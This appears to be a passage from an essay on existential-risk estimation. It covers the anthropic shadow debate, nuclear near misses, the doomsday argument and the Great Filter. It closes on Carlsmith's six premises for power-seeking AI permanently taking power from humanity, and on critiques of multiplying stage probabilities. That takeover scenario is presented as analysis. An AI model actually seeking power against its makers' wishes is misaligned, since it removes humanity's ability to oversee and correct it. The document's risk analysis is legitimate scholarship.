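The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the formation date is evidence about very few hazards. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms early and one that forms late have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the formation date is no evidence about the rate. In the December 2005 version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft and rely on the formation date only for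 vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed there.

Kent also disputed their conclusion that the annual risk from colliders is below 1 in a trillion. They assumed that dangerous collisions are at least a thousand times more common in nature than in a collider, but on the most cautious assumptions the ratio could be as low as ten.

Even if the method is sound, it covers only catastrophes that permanently sterilise a planet. A supereruption could kill every human but leave plenty of other life. Researchers therefore have to return to the record of human survival to put a limit on the risk of human extinction.

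### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow undermines their ceilings. People had to exist for some time before anyone could date fossils and calculate extinction rates. If that always takes 200,000 years, everyone who does the calculation will find a record at least that long, even if the extinction rate is high. They therefore recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which a species lasts long enough to produce observers. They tried four models of when observers appear:

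- A single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, is equally likely in every year.
- A single event becomes more likely over time, for instance because the population grows.
- Several steps have to happen in order, such as advances in tools, culture and language.
- Observers appear after a fixed time, with no element of chance.

The table gives the results of the first model for a record of 200,000 years. As before, *L* is the lowest acceptable likelihood.

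| Average wait for observers | Annual ceiling, *L* = 0.1 | Annual ceiling, *L* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 in a million | 69 in a million |
| 20,000 years | 13 in a million | 73 in a million |
| 200,000 years | 17 in a million | 81 in a million |
| Far longer | 19 in a million | 83 in a million |

The top row gives the upper limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000. The correction raises the first by at most about two thirds and the second by at most a fifth.

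Our own survival hides little of the danger from nature, because species that survive a high extinction rate by luck would develop observers early. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and observers would take a million years on average to appear. Very few such species would ever develop observers. Those few would typically do so after about 1,000 years, since hardly any would last much longer. Their scientists would therefore find a short record of survival. If observers needed two steps to appear instead of one, the typical record would be about 2,000 years. Humanity's record of 200,000 years is therefore strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

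The fixed-time model removes this possibility by assuming that observers always take τ years to appear. The corrected likelihood of an extinction rate μ is then e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after observers appeared count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, 5,000 years of the record remain, and the looser ceiling rises to 2.303/5,000, or about 1 in 2,200 a year. If τ is 200,000 years, there is no ceiling because no record remains.

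The second and third models can come close to this. For example, if observers need 16 steps and the steps are slow enough, a 200,000-year record would be typical even at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year. But observers would then have a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject such models because chance plays a part in almost every biological and cultural process. They consider an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, but a 37% chance of lasting 10,000. If science had more than about a 1 in 180 million chance of developing within 10,000 years, scientists would be more likely to find a short record of human survival than a long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a figure of 1 in 200 million for this chance, and think it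 would be "exceptionally overconfident" to rate it any lower.

There is also some evidence that the timing can vary. Symbolic art and other modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. This counts against a fixed timetable, but it does not show how early science could have started, because carving patterns is very different from dating fossils.

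Most other great apes show no sharp fall in population around the time of the Toba eruption, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. If humans had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, we would expect to see greater population losses among these related species.

### Thomas's rebuttal

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the estimates need no correction. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he imagines a world in which each generation faces a chance P of a supereruption, and people have a known chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, works out from the rocks how often eruptions have happened. Should he use that frequency as his estimate of P, or raise it to allow for the shadow?

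Thomas answers that Jack should use the frequency, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should trust the observed share of heads. To show this, he starts with the coin case and changes one thing at a time.

In the first example, Jacob tosses a coin repeatedly to find its chance of landing heads while his dog watches. She has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she stays quiet throughout. Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, because it is only evidence of how many heads there were, and he has already counted them. If he counted *k* heads, and Q is the chance that she stays quiet after each one, then the chance of hearing no barks is Q^*k*, whether the coin is fair or biased.

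The next example is a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth from a planet with no extinction risk. Eruptions replace heads, and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill would exist even if everyone on Earth had died, so no catastrophe on Earth is in her anthropic shadow. Like Jacob, she should use the observed frequency as her estimate.

Finally, Thomas compares Jill with Jack, who knows the same history and the same value of Q. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered a dead Earth, but Thomas thinks this makes no difference, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what else they might have found. So if Jill should trust the frequency, Jack should too.

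### Where the correction goes wrong

Thomas thinks the comparison with survivorship bias is misleading. The centenarians' health was no evidence for their diet because the researcher went looking for people who had reached 100, and would have found some whatever the diet's effect. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence that the diet was healthy.

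Thomas makes the same point with an example about fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so a catch of large fish is no evidence about whether the pond contains small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so her inability to catch one does not by itself make her evidence worthless. Thomas compares humanity's survival to the second case, because the existence of people after so many generations is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

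The 5.5 example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 periods, a frequency of 1 in 11, and knows that people had a 10% chance of surviving each one. He compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period, 1/2 and 1/11.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no fatal eruption in 22 periods | 0.0000019 | 0.15 | 1/11, by about 79,000 times |
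| Chance of two eruptions, given no fatal one | 0.28 | 0.019 | 1/2, by about 15 times |
| Chance of both | 0.00000055 | 0.0028 | 1/11, by about 5,200 times |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among worlds with survivors, those with a high eruption rate are more likely to show two eruptions. But the first row shows that worlds with a high eruption rate would hardly ever have survivors. When both rows are taken into account, 1/11 fits about 5,200 times as well as 1/2. A coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses would give the same ratio, so the correction has cancelled out.

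Using the second row alone is a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence. Thomas compares it to misreading a medical test. Suppose a test misses only 1% of cases and never gives a false alarm. A negative result is strong evidence against the disease, but a patient who had a 99.9% chance of having it before the test still has a 91% chance afterward. Similarly, Jack's two eruptions are evidence for a higher rate than he would have guessed from survival alone, but survival had already made him confident that the rate was very low.

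Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters leads to the same result. In the notation used here, the probability that an observer exists and finds *k* disasters in *N* periods is proportional to P^*k*(1 − P)^(*N* − *k*)Q^*k*. The deadliness of the disasters affects only Q^*k*, which does not contain P, so the value of P that best fits the evidence is *k*/*N*, the observed frequency.

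Thomas finds the same omission in the four observer models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how likely a species is to last 200,000 years, given that it lasted long enough to produce observers. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted *t* years and that observers have appeared by now. For an extinction rate μ, the probability of this is

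F(*t*) × e^(−μ*t*)

where F(*t*) is the chance that a species surviving for *t* years has produced observers by then. That chance does not depend on μ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every extinction rate by the same amount and leaves their ratios unchanged. The ceiling goes back to 1 in 87,000 a year, even in the fixed-time model. If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to show that the fixed-time model was implausible.

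For vacuum decay, using all the evidence makes the limit stricter. Our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, which rules out an average interval shorter than about 4.5 billion years at the 95% level. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit was 2.5 billion years.

Thomas compares the absence of past catastrophes that nobody could survive to a coin landing tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads is probably a little above zero, so the observed frequency of zero is probably too low. But the run of tails is still good evidence that heads are rare, and the error in the frequency has nothing to do with observers.

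The missing giant craters have a similar explanation. If a 100-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth once every billion years on average, there would be a 99.9% chance of no impact in the last million years. The absence of such a crater from that period is weak evidence about giant impacts because a million years is a short time, and it would be equally weak evidence for a geologist on Mars.

### The premise still in dispute

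Thomas assumes that if Jacob knows a coin's chance of landing heads, his confidence that it will land heads should equal that chance. This is hard to doubt for an ordinary coin. But a fatal eruption also changes how many people will ever exist, and philosophers disagree about how people should reason when their evidence includes which person they are.

Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is. He knows only that the world contains either 10 people or 100, and that one of them is called Jacob. He has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one, so learning his name multiplies the odds of the small world by ten. If a coin toss determined which world exists, learning his name would also change how confident he should be that the coin landed heads, so his confidence cannot match the coin's known chance both before and after.

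Thomas thinks it should match afterwards, because that is the normal situation. He also thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on what to believe in such a strange state of ignorance. He expects this to be controversial. He further assumes that someone who could be either Jack or Jill should consider both equally likely, whatever the eruption rate. A critic could reject this assumption, but would have to explain why being Jack is in itself evidence of frequent eruptions.

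*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* tests the anthropic shadow against the two main theories of this kind of evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. In one example, a past war had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, with both equally likely beforehand. Under either theory, someone born after the war should assign a probability of only 1.1% to the 99% risk. The theories can give different answers when the remaining possibilities contain different numbers of people, but neither supports the claim that survivors learn nothing.

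Defenders of the anthropic shadow can avoid this result by treating their own existence as certain. *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests that idea with a game of Russian roulette that uses two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. A player who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to keep it.

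One commenter, Jonas Moss, argued that people must take their existence as given because they could never observe the alternative. He largely withdrew the argument after considering the second round, but remained uncomfortable with pretending that people could have observed their own non-existence.

A more promising defence assumes that there are many inhabited planets. Some people would then survive somewhere even if catastrophes were common, so the existence of survivors would not be surprising. But survival hides the danger in this case only if people compare themselves just with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. If they include observers from earlier times, living this late is again evidence that catastrophes are rare. Including everyone who will ever live adds the doomsday argument, which is a separate reason for pessimism about the future.

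*Against Anthropic Shadow* also objects that nobody has a clear way to decide which aliens are at the "same" point in history as us. Bostrom himself has argued that such conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they do not depend heavily on which observers people compare themselves with, and the anthropic shadow argument does not meet that standard.

In the discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, another critique, a defender proposed a game in which a player tosses two fair coins and dies if both land on 1. Suppose the player has seen each coin land on 1, but never both at once. The next toss still has a one in four chance of killing the player, even though they have survived every toss so far. The critic agreed with the calculation, but pointed out that the chance would be the same if two 1s opened a box containing a diamond instead. A player who has survived for a while can still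 be in great danger, but they can work this out from what they know about the coins, without any special rule for death.

Two papers bear indirectly on the dispute. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that reasoning about selection works the same way for any set of things that might have been filtered, whether or not they are observers. This fits Thomas's comparison between fatal eruptions and a barking dog. *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle* (2025) traces some misuse of anthropic reasoning to uncertainty about what its terms refer to in physical settings. Deciding which aliens count as our contemporaries is one such problem.

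Thomas has the stronger argument. The remaining defences of the opposing view require either ignoring obvious evidence about the guns or choosing a very particular group of observers. But his conclusion depends on a view about self-locating evidence that some philosophers reject, so the question is not mathematically settled.

### What this does to the ranking

The different answers give different upper limits on the risk of natural extinction. These are the looser limits, with *L* set to 0.1 and a record of 200,000 years.

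| Treatment of the survival record | Ceiling per century |
|---|---|
| No correction, as Thomas recommends | 0.11% |
| First observer model, with the largest correction | 0.19% |
| Corrected for a fixed wait of 195,000 years | 4.5% |
| Corrected for a fixed wait of 200,000 years | none |

The first two rows support almost the same ranking. Over the 78 years that the 2022 tournament covered, the second ceiling comes to about 0.15%, still below 0.25%, the low end of the AI experts' range.

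The last two rows would remove most of the support that humanity's survival gives the ranking. A ceiling of 4.5% is above Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and with no ceiling, analysts could not even infer from the record that natural risk is below his 10% for AI. Natural risks could still be low, but analysts would have to estimate each hazard from other evidence. The shadow would affect some hazards much more than others. Estimates for asteroids and exploding stars would hardly change, because astronomers can observe both directly, while estimates for supereruptions would be less secure. The greatest loss would be the limit on undiscovered hazards, because there is no other direct way to count them.

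The extinction rates of other mammals would still suggest a low total, since even the highest published one comes to only 0.018% per century.

Mistakenly multiplying published estimates of natural risk by a factor such as 5.5 could change the order of risks with similar estimates, though it would leave AI well ahead. A factor of 5.5 would raise Ord's total for natural causes from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800 per century, which is far below his estimate for AI but more than half his estimate for nuclear war. If a tenth of such events are survivable, the largest possible factor is ten, which would make the risk from natural causes equal to that from nuclear war.

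If Thomas is right, nobody should make that correction, and Baum's objection about modern life is the only one that still applies to the 0.11% ceiling. Jill the Martian would have to take that objection as seriously as anyone on Earth.

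## What near misses, the doomsday argument and the silent sky can show

The anthropic shadow, if it were real, would mainly raise estimates of natural risk. People also argue from their position as observers that human-caused risk is high, citing nuclear wars that almost happened, how early in history they seem to have been born, and the absence of aliens.

### Counting close calls

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people disagree about whether this shows safety or luck. In 2014 Chatham House, a British research institute, argued that individuals had prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying protocol. CRASSH's *less hollywood more car crash* gives a calmer explanation. False alarms and crises happen often, so since none has led to nuclear war, each must be fairly unlikely to escalate.

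The yearly chance of war is roughly the number of close calls per year multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. Decades without war put a ceiling on this product, but counting close calls does not lower that ceiling. Suppose there have been 40 close calls in 81 years. By the looser test used earlier for survival records, the chance of escalation is at most 5.6% per close call, which gives a ceiling of 2.8% a year. If historians found 400 close calls instead, the ceiling per close call would fall to 0.57%, but the yearly ceiling would still be 2.8%, the same figure an analyst would get by ignoring close calls altogether.

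The count becomes useful when someone has other evidence about escalation. The table compares a person who knows that each close call has a 1% chance of causing war with one who thinks the chance is either 10% or 0.1% and initially considers both equally likely.

| Close calls in 81 years, none leading to war | Yearly risk if escalation is known to be 1% | Yearly risk if escalation is either 10% or 0.1% |
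|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| 40 | 0.49% | 0.12% |

For the first person, ten times as many close calls means ten times the risk. The second person should worry less, because 40 close calls that ended peacefully make the 10% figure very hard to believe.

*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses in the field* takes its escalation rate from other fields, where there are about 100 close calls for each disaster. It assumes that many nuclear near misses remain unknown, and concludes that war was very likely and that we live in an improbable world where it didn't happen. But if there were 400 close calls, each with a 1% chance of causing war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been only about 2%. A more reasonable conclusion is that the borrowed ratio is wrong for nuclear weapons.

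### How close were they?

A better approach is to study what happened in each incident. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss that came up tails, meaning peace. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before landing, as in a near miss, that is a reason to worry about the next toss.

Hellman's model is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until 2000. That year a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures pierced a tank. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests using war games and past failures of deterrence, such as the start of the First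 World War, though these are less similar to a nuclear crisis than fires on other aircraft are to a fire on Concorde.

Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because at the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, there would be about fifteen crises in a thousand years, and at least one would probably lead to war.

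That depends on how dangerous the Cuban Missile Crisis was. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. With one such crisis every 66 years, the yearly risk would be 0.5% to 0.8%, which is within Hellman's range. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance at 1%, which gives a yearly risk of 0.015%. That is well below Hellman's lower limit, though smaller crises and accidents would add to it. The two men had access to much the same information during the crisis.

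Later discoveries did not settle the matter. During the crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks that if this is true, 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of launch. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites another account, in which Arkhipov helped to calm the captain but the submarine never came close to firing. The paper lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war but gives no probability, because experts disagree about how close each one came.

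Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, averages Kennedy's and Bundy's views to estimate a 21.3% chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war. He assumes that war would have required a major attack, such as an invasion of Cuba, and that such an attack would have had a 50% chance of turning nuclear. He lowers his estimate to 11.5% because no such attack took place, and then to 7.5% to account for other crises that also ended peacefully.

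Lundgren's estimate for accidents depends heavily on one incident. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts this as a case in which the Soviet system mistook an accident for an attack, because its procedures required Petrov to report a real attack. Including the incident raises his estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War from 14.6% to 34.9%.

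The incident ended peacefully, yet including it more than doubles the estimate. The increase is reasonable if Petrov's decision was a fluke, because the warning system had failed and another officer might have followed the rules. If most officers would have doubted an attack with only five missiles, then human judgement was a working safeguard and the incident is much less alarming. We cannot tell which description is right by counting incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that forecasters would need many cases of nuclear use and near misses to learn how accurate their estimates are.

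Lundgren puts the total chance of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, including conventional wars that could have turned nuclear. Estimates this high are alarming for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but they matter less for extinction. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, as Hellman estimates, and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed, the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war is 1 in 100,000. This is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' looser ceiling on natural risk.

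### Most nuclear wars would leave observers

Some people extend the anthropic shadow to nuclear war. The essay *we live in the luckiest timeline* says that people can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risk from having survived the Cold War. Thomas's reply would apply even if nuclear war always caused extinction, which it almost certainly would not. One commenter on the essay argued that a nuclear war in 1950 or 1970 would have killed at most a quarter of humanity.

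The author answered that any large death toll still produces some bias, since fewer people would be left to observe the world after the war. This is true, but the bias is small. If half of 1,000 planets like ours had a nuclear war that killed a quarter of their people, about 57% of the remaining people across all the planets would live on peaceful ones, compared with 50% if the wars had killed nobody. If only 1% of the planets had a war, over 99% of people would live on peaceful ones. You would therefore still be about 1.7 times as likely to find yourself at peace if 1% of planets had a war as if half did, compared with about twice as likely if there were no bias.

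In a discussion titled *nuclear war anthropics*, one participant suggests that the bias could be larger because a war would destroy universities and leave survivors too busy to think about such questions. If a war cut the number of people asking these questions to a tenth, those asking would be only 1.1 times as likely to see peace.

This version counts only people who ask a particular question, and there is no obvious reason not to narrow the group further, to people who know some other fact. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* gives the example of King George VI, who had five siblings. Nobody could know this in a world where he had six. If "otherwise you wouldn't be here to ask" explained the lack of a nuclear war, it would also explain the size of the king's family and every other known fact. The same reasoning would make it hard to explain why observers find two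 world wars in their past.

Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors instead use selection to argue that our survival could hide a long-overdue catastrophe, which a small human action could set off, like a pin touching an overinflated balloon. Their main worry is runaway global warming. In their simplified example, half of all planets like Earth suffer a sterilising disaster every 100 million years. The Earth would then have had about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years without one, which is a strong reason to think that such disasters are much rarer. Turchin and his co-authors are right that the past is a poor guide to actions nobody has tried before, but that would be true without any selection effect.

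### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a version independently. The argument starts from the idea that people should think of themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who will ever live.

Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion, because history ends early, or 20 trillion, because it ends late. Before considering their own place in the order of births, someone gives the early end a 10% chance. Their chance of having that place is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 20 trillion under the larger. Because the place is 100 times as likely under the smaller total, the odds of an early end rise from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%.

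This calculation does not include the cause of the ending. The next table divides the same 10% and 90% among invented causes.

| How history ends | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early, because of AI | 6% | 55.0% |
| Early, because of an engineered disease | 3% | 27.5% |
| Early, because of a natural disaster | 1% | 9.2% |
| Late, because of human activity | 30% | 2.8% |
| Late, because of a natural disaster | 60% | 5.5% |

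The doomsday argument makes every early cause 9.2 times as likely, so AI remains six times as likely as a natural disaster to end history early. The total for human causes rises from 39% to 85%, but only because the example assumed that they would mostly strike early. Someone who expected an early supereruption and a late AI catastrophe would have to raise the natural total instead. The argument therefore cannot help anyone decide whether AI or an asteroid is more likely to cause extinction this century.

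AI raises the question of who counts as an observer. If trillions of machines with minds like ours replaced humanity, their takeover might not be an early end to observers. The doomsday argument would then be a reason to think that kind of takeover less likely.

The result also depends on whether people count years or births. Gott's version counts years. If humanity is at a random point in its total lifespan and has existed for 200,000 years, the chance that it ends within the next century is 100/200,100, or 0.05%. The same calculation with births gives 13/130, or 10%, because about 117 billion people have been born so far and about 13 billion more will be born in the next century at the present rate. The second answer is 200 times the first, although neither uses any information about weapons, AI or asteroids.

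The standard objection uses the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's own existence as evidence for a larger population. In the example, the late end involves 100 times as many people, so the odds of an early end first fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 900. Taking the person's place in the order of births into account then multiplies these odds by 100. The two effects cancel, and the probability of an early end returns to 10%.

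The self-indication assumption has a consequence that many people find absurd. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who must choose between two theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under the assumption, she should be almost certain of the theory with more observers before anyone does an experiment, and should keep betting on it even after experiments favour the other by a million to one. The objection to the doomsday argument that relies on this assumption is therefore strong but not decisive. The dispute does not affect how to rank dangers that could strike at the same time.

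### The Great Filter

The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, yet astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life around any star but the Sun. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a visible, spacefaring civilisation the Great Filter. Humanity has already passed the main barrier if it is the origin of life, but the barrier is still ahead if civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after inventing advanced technology. Some people suggest that AI is that barrier.

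They first have to show that the silence needs such an explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, examine the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets for each star with planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts.

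Researchers usually enter a single best guess for each term, which hides how little they know. In a simplified example, Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine unknown numbers to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each number could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. But if each number is drawn at random from its range, several are sometimes very small at once, and the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

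The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. Using their own ranges for each term, Sandberg and colleagues find an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but a 52% chance that we are alone in it. The average is high because a few of the possible values are very large. When they account for the silent sky, the chance that we are alone rises to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they use.

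They then ask which terms the silence should change. The strongest evidence, that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, lowers their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by 37 orders of magnitude but leaves their median for how long civilisations last at about a million years. With the other observations, that lifespan falls by at most about half. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon die out. Their conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, for example by finding that life had started separately on several nearby planets.

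Another problem with AI as the filter is that AI might itself be visible. Suppose 10,000 civilisations have arisen in the galaxy. If AI destroyed 99% of them, 100 would be left for us to notice, so it would have to destroy practically all of them to explain the silence. Nearly all the AI systems would also have to stay quiet, because if just 1% of them spread to other stars, there would be about 100 machine civilisations in the galaxy. A survey of 100,000 other galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, and it would have detected machines as easily as living things.

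An AI could destroy its makers and then break down or have no reason to expand, but this would have to happen almost every time to explain the silent sky. Nuclear war and engineered diseases explain it more easily in this respect because they leave no successor that could expand, though they would have to kill everyone or permanently prevent recovery.

People who use the self-indication assumption to answer the doomsday argument should also favour a universe in which many civilisations reach our stage. In that universe, the silence means that very few get much further. The researcher Katja Grace has argued on this basis that we should expect a filter ahead of us. She also notes that an AI spreading across space could not be that filter. Her reasoning therefore raises the estimated risk from disasters that leave nothing behind, and from AI only if it goes quiet after replacing its makers.

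## Whether simplicity favours one risk over another

Like the doomsday argument, an appeal to simplicity attracts people partly because it seems to show how much danger they are in without any study of weapons or machines. Some sceptics think an AI catastrophe is too complicated a story to be likely. Some people who fear AI find the case for worry strong because it fits in a sentence. Others think it simplest to assume that this century is no more dangerous than any other.

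People on all sides of the comparison can cite Occam's razor, the principle that entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, although that wording is not his. When two hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, the one with fewer assumptions deserves more confidence. The principle applies to hypotheses about how the world works, and does not favour outcomes because they are short to describe or undramatic.

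The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made the idea precise in the 1960s. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that produces predictions, and gave shorter programs a higher prior. If the shortest program for a hypothesis H is K bits long, then

P(H) ∝ 2^(−K)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Evidence can reverse this. If the observations are 100,000 times as likely under the longer hypothesis, it ends up about 98 times as probable as the shorter one.

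Nobody can use this formula to calculate the risk from AI. The length of a program depends on the programming language, which people have to choose before they see the data, and no method can always find the shortest program. But the formula does show that the razor applies to the length of the laws. A law of gravity with an exception that makes asteroids swerve around inhabited planets is more reassuring than the ordinary law, but it is also longer, so it has a lower prior. The simpler law implies that asteroids will sometimes hit people.

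"Each patient infects two others" is a very short rule, but after 33 rounds of infection it gives more new cases than there are people on Earth. Real epidemics slow down because people become immune or stay at home. A model that includes these effects is longer, but epidemiologists prefer it because it fits the evidence far better.

A shorter prediction is not necessarily more probable. "Everyone dies" is no longer than "everyone lives", and adding words can even make a prediction more probable. For example, "an asteroid or a volcano will kill everyone" is at least as likely as "an asteroid will kill everyone". The probability of an outcome is the sum of its chances under every hypothesis that allows it, including the complicated ones.

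### Catastrophes that need many steps

A better sceptical argument is that several things must all go wrong before AI destroys humanity. This argument relies on the rules of probability rather than Occam's razor. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all six happen is about 26%.

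In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument for this risk into six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
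| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

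Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. That figure has no end date and also covers other ways for AI to cause disaster, so it is not quite the same estimate.

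Faster progress in AI cannot alone explain why Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10% in 2022. If his first two premises were certain and the probabilities of the other four stayed the same, the estimate would be 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about controlling AI, or have given more weight to catastrophes that do not fit his six premises.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this method altogether. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied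 74%.

Yudkowsky first criticises people for multiplying the wrong probabilities. Suppose Silver had thought Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Trump would then have a 50% chance of passing any single stage considered alone. But his chance of passing all six would be 27%, because a strong candidate would probably pass most of them. After four successes, Trump would almost certainly be a strong candidate, with an 81% chance of passing the last two stages.

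Carlsmith avoids the basic form of this mistake, since each of his percentages assumes that the earlier premises are true, but readers can easily reintroduce it. When Thorstad restates the six premises, he drops the conditions, which does no harm because he discusses the premises without multiplying them. A reader who estimated each of Thorstad's versions separately and multiplied the results would probably get too low an overall probability. Even careful forecasters find it hard to imagine how much they would learn from a surprise. For example, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seizing power, people would know much more about AI than they do now.

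People are also reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities. If someone splits an 80% step into four smaller ones, each needs a probability of about 95% to keep the total at 80%. If they think 95% sounds overconfident and give each step 80% instead, the total falls to 41%. With enough steps, this habit can make almost anything look unlikely, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding them. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that such arguments may sound especially persuasive to readers who have learned to distrust detailed stories.

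Yudkowsky's last criticism is that people forget other routes to the same outcome. If there are five independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without the strong incentives in his second premise.

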